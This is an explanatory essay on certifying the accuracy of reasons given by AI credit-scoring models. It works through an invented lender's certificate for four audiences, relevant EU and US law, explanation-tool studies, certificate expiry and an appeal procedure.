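The four versions below use the same invented test, plus a second test of 368 applications for the longer rule. The lender gives all four versions the same certificate number so that anyone can compare them.

The developer's version reads:

> The rule is a debt ratio above 45% and a payment missed in the last 12 months. Default model 4.2, with a limit of 25%, refused 978 of 1,000 sampled applications that met the rule. The sample was drawn from all complete applications from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. The lower bound on the rule's precision is 96.7% (Clopper–Pearson, 97.5% confidence), above the required 95%. All 22 exceptions had a house as security. The debt condition alone has a precision of 43%. For near-copies of this application, the rule's precision is 95.3% at σ = 3 and 73.1% at σ = 1.

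The figure has a dot for each of the 1,000 applications, placed by the model's estimated chance of default, with a vertical line at the 25% limit. The 22 approved applications are to the left of the line in a different colour, and selecting one opens the form. The developer can see whether these exceptions are close to the limit or far below it, which the count alone doesn't show.

The loan officer's version leaves out the statistical method but keeps the exceptions:

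> The model nearly always refuses applicants whose debts exceed 45% of their income and who missed a payment in the last year. In a test on 1,000 past applications that met both conditions, it refused 978. The 22 applicants it approved had all offered a house as security. In a second test, on applicants who met both conditions but offered no house, it refused all 368. This applicant offered no house. These tests do not show that the applicant would default. The debts and the missed payment on file are worth checking before you uphold the refusal, and you can overrule the model.

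Here the figure is a decision path with three questions about the debts, the missed payment and the house. Answering "yes", "yes" and "no" leads to "refused: 368 of 368 tested". The path for applicants who offered a house ends with "approved: 22 of 22 seen, no separate test", and the other branches end with "not tested".

The auditor receives all nine entries of the specimen certificate, the other three versions, and a record of how the lender ran the tests:

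> The lender's software compared 200 candidate rules on one set of applications. The lender chose this rule and fixed the population, the required precision and the confidence level on 5 October 2026, before drawing the test sample. This was the first rule it submitted. The attachments are the sampling code and its random seed, the 1,000 sampled applications, the model's answer to each, the same records for the second test, and the cryptographic commitment that identifies model 4.2.

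The auditor's figure has one row for each group of applicants, with a point for the precision in the sample, a line extending to the lower bound, and a vertical mark at the required 95%. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 sampled applicants were self-employed and the model refused 113 of them. The lower bound is then only about 89% at 95% confidence, so the row is labeled "95% not established". For everyone else, with 865 refusals out of 880, the bound is about 97%. The overall pass is still valid, but the auditor can see that it doesn't establish 95% precision for the self-employed alone.

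The applicant's letter is the shortest:

> We have refused your application. Your form shows that your debts are more than 45% of your income and that you missed a payment in the last 12 months. Our computer system nearly always refuses applications with both. When we tested 1,000 past applications with both, it refused 978. Overall, it refuses about 18 in every 100 applications. It also looks at other facts, which are listed on our website with the full test results. This does not mean that you would have failed to repay the loan, or that we would approve you if one of these facts changed. If either fact is wrong, or you want to discuss the decision, you can call the number below to speak to someone who can change it.

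The figure has two grids of 1,000 dots each. In the first, labelled "applications with both of these", 978 dots are filled and 22 are empty. In the second, labelled "all applications", 180 are filled. The key reads "filled: refused; empty: approved". The sentence about other facts follows the ICO's *Task 3*, which advises organisations to tell staff and the people affected that add-on explanation tools don't give a full picture of a model.

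Applicants who act on such letters may change the population that the certificate describes. Bhatt and colleagues describe a patient who loses weight because a model's explanation listed weight as a risk. If the patient still has high blood pressure, which the model doesn't measure directly, the model may now underestimate the danger. In the lender's case, word might spread that people with high debts can get a loan by offering a house as security. If enough of them did so, the rule's precision would fall below 95%, and it would no longer pass the test cited in the letters.

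## Issuing, renewing and withdrawing a certificate

The test results in all four versions of the certificate come from the lender, which has an interest in passing. A refused applicant can't repeat the test, and the lender may replace its model soon after sending the letter. Other people can rely on the result only if somebody independent runs the test, signs the result, and withdraws it when it stops being true.

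### What a certificate does for people who can't check

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reviews management research on certificates and seven programmes and proposals for certifying AI. It describes a certificate's main purpose as narrowing the gap between what a supplier knows and what outsiders know. Some properties show up only after many observations. An applicant who sees a single refusal can't judge the precision of the lender's rule, but a certifier can collect a thousand refusals and estimate it. Other properties, such as how many rules the lender tried before one passed, can't be learned from any number of decisions, so the certifier needs access to the lender's records.

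A certificate can be false because the product never met the criteria, or true but useless because meeting them doesn't achieve the scheme's purpose. For example, a scheme that rewarded only precision would push lenders to give reasons too long for applicants to use.

To keep certificates accurate, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment by independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the supplier's documents. They cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in which certified companies were more likely to have the required practices, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, and they may arise because well-run companies are more willing to apply.

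A certifier has difficulty staying independent when the parties it certifies pay it, because it loses income whenever it drives an applicant away. Cihon and colleagues warn of this moral hazard in a Danish labelling programme, then under development, in which one organisation would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits, all funded by certification fees.

A lender can get a false certificate even from honest certifiers by choosing among them. Suppose a rule's precision is just below the required 95%, and ten certifiers each test it on their own sample at a 95% confidence level. The chance that at least one passes it is about 40%, and the lender can publish that result and discard the other nine. A public register would prevent this if the lender had to enter each rule before testing and a third party assigned the certifier. The register would have to show failures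 as well as passes, and the certifier's fee should be the same for both.

### What the issuer adds to the test result

The specimen certificate already states the property, the population, the required precision and the confidence level. An issuer would have to add entries like these, which are again invented:

| Entry | For the lender's rule |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The body that drew the sample and ran the test, who assigned it, and who paid |
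| Model identity | The cryptographic commitment to model 4.2, printed on every letter |
| Test data | Public: the sampling code and a statistical description of the 1,000 applications. For the regulator only: the applications themselves |
| Scope | Reasons for refusals by model 4.2, on complete applications only |
| Dates | Issued 20 October 2026; expires 20 April 2027, or earlier if a listed change occurs |
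| Challenge | A contact at the issuer, not the lender, with access to a stored copy of model 4.2 |

The public gets only a description of the applications, because they contain other people's financial details. Outsiders can't rerun the test from a description, so somebody they trust has to hold the full records.

No formula gives the right expiry date, so the six-month period is based on a guess about how quickly this lender's applicants change. Renewal, like any second test, needs a fresh sample.

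### What European law asks of an explanation

The EU's AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must state the accuracy of the system's predictions, but not of its explanations. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of those decisions. Neither article specifies how often an explanation must be right. Amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

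Data protection law already applies, and the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted its requirements in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score indicating very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy. The Vienna court hearing the dispute saw clear signs that the agency's information was untrue, and asked the Court of Justice whether she had a right to enough information to check it.

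The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough.

The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, but the ruling sets no accuracy level or testing method. It also doesn't adopt the Vienna court expert's proposal that the agency give the customer a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could verify the explanation. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The certifier's full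 records could go to the regulator or a court in the same way.

The Court's suggestion describes a counterfactual, so a European lender might need to certify one as well as its rule.

### US rules on reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the principal reasons in a US refusal notice to be specific. Under its text, as quoted on BankersOnline, a lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) doesn't require a particular number of reasons. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the notice must name a factor the lender considered but need not say how or why it counted against the applicant.

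In 2022 the CFPB came closer to asking for evidence. Its Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for the lender to identify them (summarised in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*). *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports that the circular also reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of methods that approximate a model, but did not specify how.

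The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. It withdrew 67 documents in all, and NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the CFPB did not question their content. Regulation B is still binding. The CFPB amended it with effect from 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, discouraging applicants, and special credit programmes. Lenders must therefore still give applicants reasons for their decisions, but the CFPB no longer explicitly reminds them to check the explanation software.

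From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection. Seeing the data would help an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment, but it wouldn't reveal whether the missed payment was a real reason for the refusal.

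### Standards and existing schemes

Technical standards could supply the missing numbers, but so far they mostly describe methods. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification, covers approaches to explainability and the objectives each one suits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning separates the explanations engineers and accident investigators need from those pilots need during a flight. It calls for explanations to be clear, relevant and timely for the person using them. Neither document sets a minimum precision or confidence level that a lender could put on its certificate.

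Singapore's AI Verify is a working scheme that includes explainability. It combines software tests with a checklist of an organisation's processes, for which the organisation supplies evidence. The explainability test uses methods such as SHAP to calculate and report how much each feature contributes to a model's outputs, but it doesn't measure whether those explanations are faithful. The scheme doesn't set a pass mark either, so a lender could complete it and still not know whether the reasons in its letters were true.

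### A trial with 3,000 refused applicants

Blattner and colleagues worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, to test explanation tools on the task that Regulation B creates. They used real US credit records from 2009 to 2017 to train several models to predict default, treated anyone with a predicted risk above 10% as refused, and selected 3,000 of those applicants. Five companies' tools and four open-source versions then listed the four features that had contributed most to each refusal.

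Nobody knew the correct reasons for the refusals, so the researchers compared the model's decisions on similar applicants. For each refused applicant, they found the other applicant closest on the four named features and checked whether the model would accept that person. If it often did, other features must have affected the decisions. In a second test, they improved the applicants' values for the four features and counted how many the model would then accept. The table gives average results for the complex models, which used hundreds of features.

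| How the tool chose four features | Look-alikes accepted | Applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive scores (four tools) | 4% | 13% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The first column is close to a test of precision. With the best group of tools, the model also refused about 96% of the look-alikes. But even randomly chosen features gave 67%, and all these figures are averages over 3,000 people.

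The two remaining tools also used SHAP but ranked features by the size of the score, ignoring its sign. The model accepted 15% to 24% of their look-alikes. A tool that ranks this way can list a feature that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. Many lenders would not expect two tools with the same name to differ this much because of a choice that might take one line of code.

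The second column shows why a true reason may not help someone get a loan. Even with the best single tool, improving all four features was enough for only 15% of applicants. The researchers point out that each feature has little weight in a model with hundreds of them, and that some applicants were far above the limit.

Good tools didn't always pick the same features, either. On the complex models, two tools that ranked features by positive SHAP scores had an average of 1.8 of their four features in common, and two LIME tools had 0.3. Grouping similar features, such as different measures of late payment, raised these averages to about 2.3 and 1.5.

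The study is the best evidence here about explanation tools in their legal setting, but the researchers couldn't test how lenders turn features into the phrases applicants read in their letters, because the data supplier had masked some of the feature names. The models also hadn't been through a bank's usual testing. The report doesn't identify which company achieved which result, so a lender can't use it to choose a supplier. The study's funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre, and an independent certificate would also have to disclose funding of this kind.

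### When a certificate stops being valid

The effect of a change depends on whether the certificate covers one letter or the lender's whole process for producing letters.

| Change | Certificate for one letter | Certificate for the process |
|---|---|---|
| The lender retrains or compresses the model, or moves the 25% limit | Still describes the old refusal, but doesn't cover new ones | Void |
| The applicants change | Still true of last year's applications, but needs a new test before reuse | Void until retested |
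| The lender changes the software or settings that choose the reasons | Unaffected if the reason stays the same | Void |
| The lender rewords the reasons | Void for the new wording | Void until retested |

An applicant refused a loan in March may appeal in June, after the lender has retrained its model. The appeal is still about why the March model rejected the application. The lender therefore has to keep that model in working order for as long as people can appeal, because nobody can check the certificate without it.

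Retraining is easy to detect if each letter carries the cryptographic commitment, because a new model has a different one. Changes in the population are gradual, and the issuer has to look for them. Suppose it checks the next 200 applications that match the lender's rule and suspends the certificate if the model approves 16 or more. That would almost never happen at the original precision of 97.8%, and would happen less than 5% of the time at exactly 95%. If the share of applicants offering a house rose to 12%, cutting the precision to 88%, the issuer would suspend the certificate about 97% of the time.

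Monitoring suspends the certificate only if there is evidence that the rule has become worse, so a small decline could go unnoticed. The certificate therefore still needs an expiry date, and to renew it the lender has to show again that the rule is good enough.

When an issuer withdraws a certificate, people who already hold a letter also have to be told. If the lender changed its explanation software on 1 March and the issuer discovered this on 1 April, everyone refused in March received a reason that the certificate did not cover. The issuer should record in a public register that the certificate is withdrawn from 1 March, and the lender should write to those applicants with a retested reason.

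### Four thousand people with a failed reason

If the lender sends 100,000 explanations a year and 4% of them fail the standard, 4,000 people receive a failing explanation, even though the lender could truthfully promise that at least 95% pass. Many of the 4,000 refusals may be correct, but the applicants could spend months fixing something that hardly affected the decision.

Proving the 95% promise would take a fairly large audit. If an issuer tested 1,000 randomly chosen letters and 40 failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.2% at 95% confidence, which is above the 5% allowed. If 80 out of 2,000 failed, the bound would be 4.8%, which is within the limit.

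Appeals alone won't reveal most of the bad letters, because applicants usually can't tell which reasons are false. If 5% of recipients appealed, and those with bad explanations were as likely to appeal as the rest, the lender would hear from 200 of the 4,000 with bad explanations, and the other 3,800 would never find out that theirs were wrong.

For a small loan model, the lender can test every letter before sending it. Testing each reason on 1,000 matching applications, and allowing up to 38 exceptions for each, would take 100 million runs of the model a year. On average, no more than 200 of the 4,000 bad explanations would pass. The lender would have to replace each failed reason and test the replacement more strictly, because it is a second attempt. With a language model, this many runs could be too expensive, and appeals would matter more.

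An appeal procedure that takes these numbers seriously would work as follows:

1. The applicant asks for a check and doesn't have to show that anything is wrong.
2. The issuer retests the stated reason on the stored model, using a fresh sample.
3. If the reason fails, the lender sends a corrected one, and any deadline for contesting the refusal starts again from that date.
4. A person with the power to change the decision reviews the refusal and the facts on file, whether or not the reason passed.
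5. The lender finds everyone else who received the failed reason and corrects their letters too.

The fourth step is separate because the reason given for a decision can be the real one and still rest on incorrect information. European data protection law already gives people the right to obtain human intervention in certain automated decisions and to contest them. The fifth step extends the effect of each successful appeal beyond a single letter, since the same two conditions might appear in hundreds of letters.

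The issuer can't estimate the overall failure rate from appeals, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Even if 30 of 100 appeals succeeded, the overall rate could be 4%. But a cluster of successful appeals from self-employed people would be a good reason to check a random sample of all letters to that group, and to suspend the certificate for the group if too many failed.
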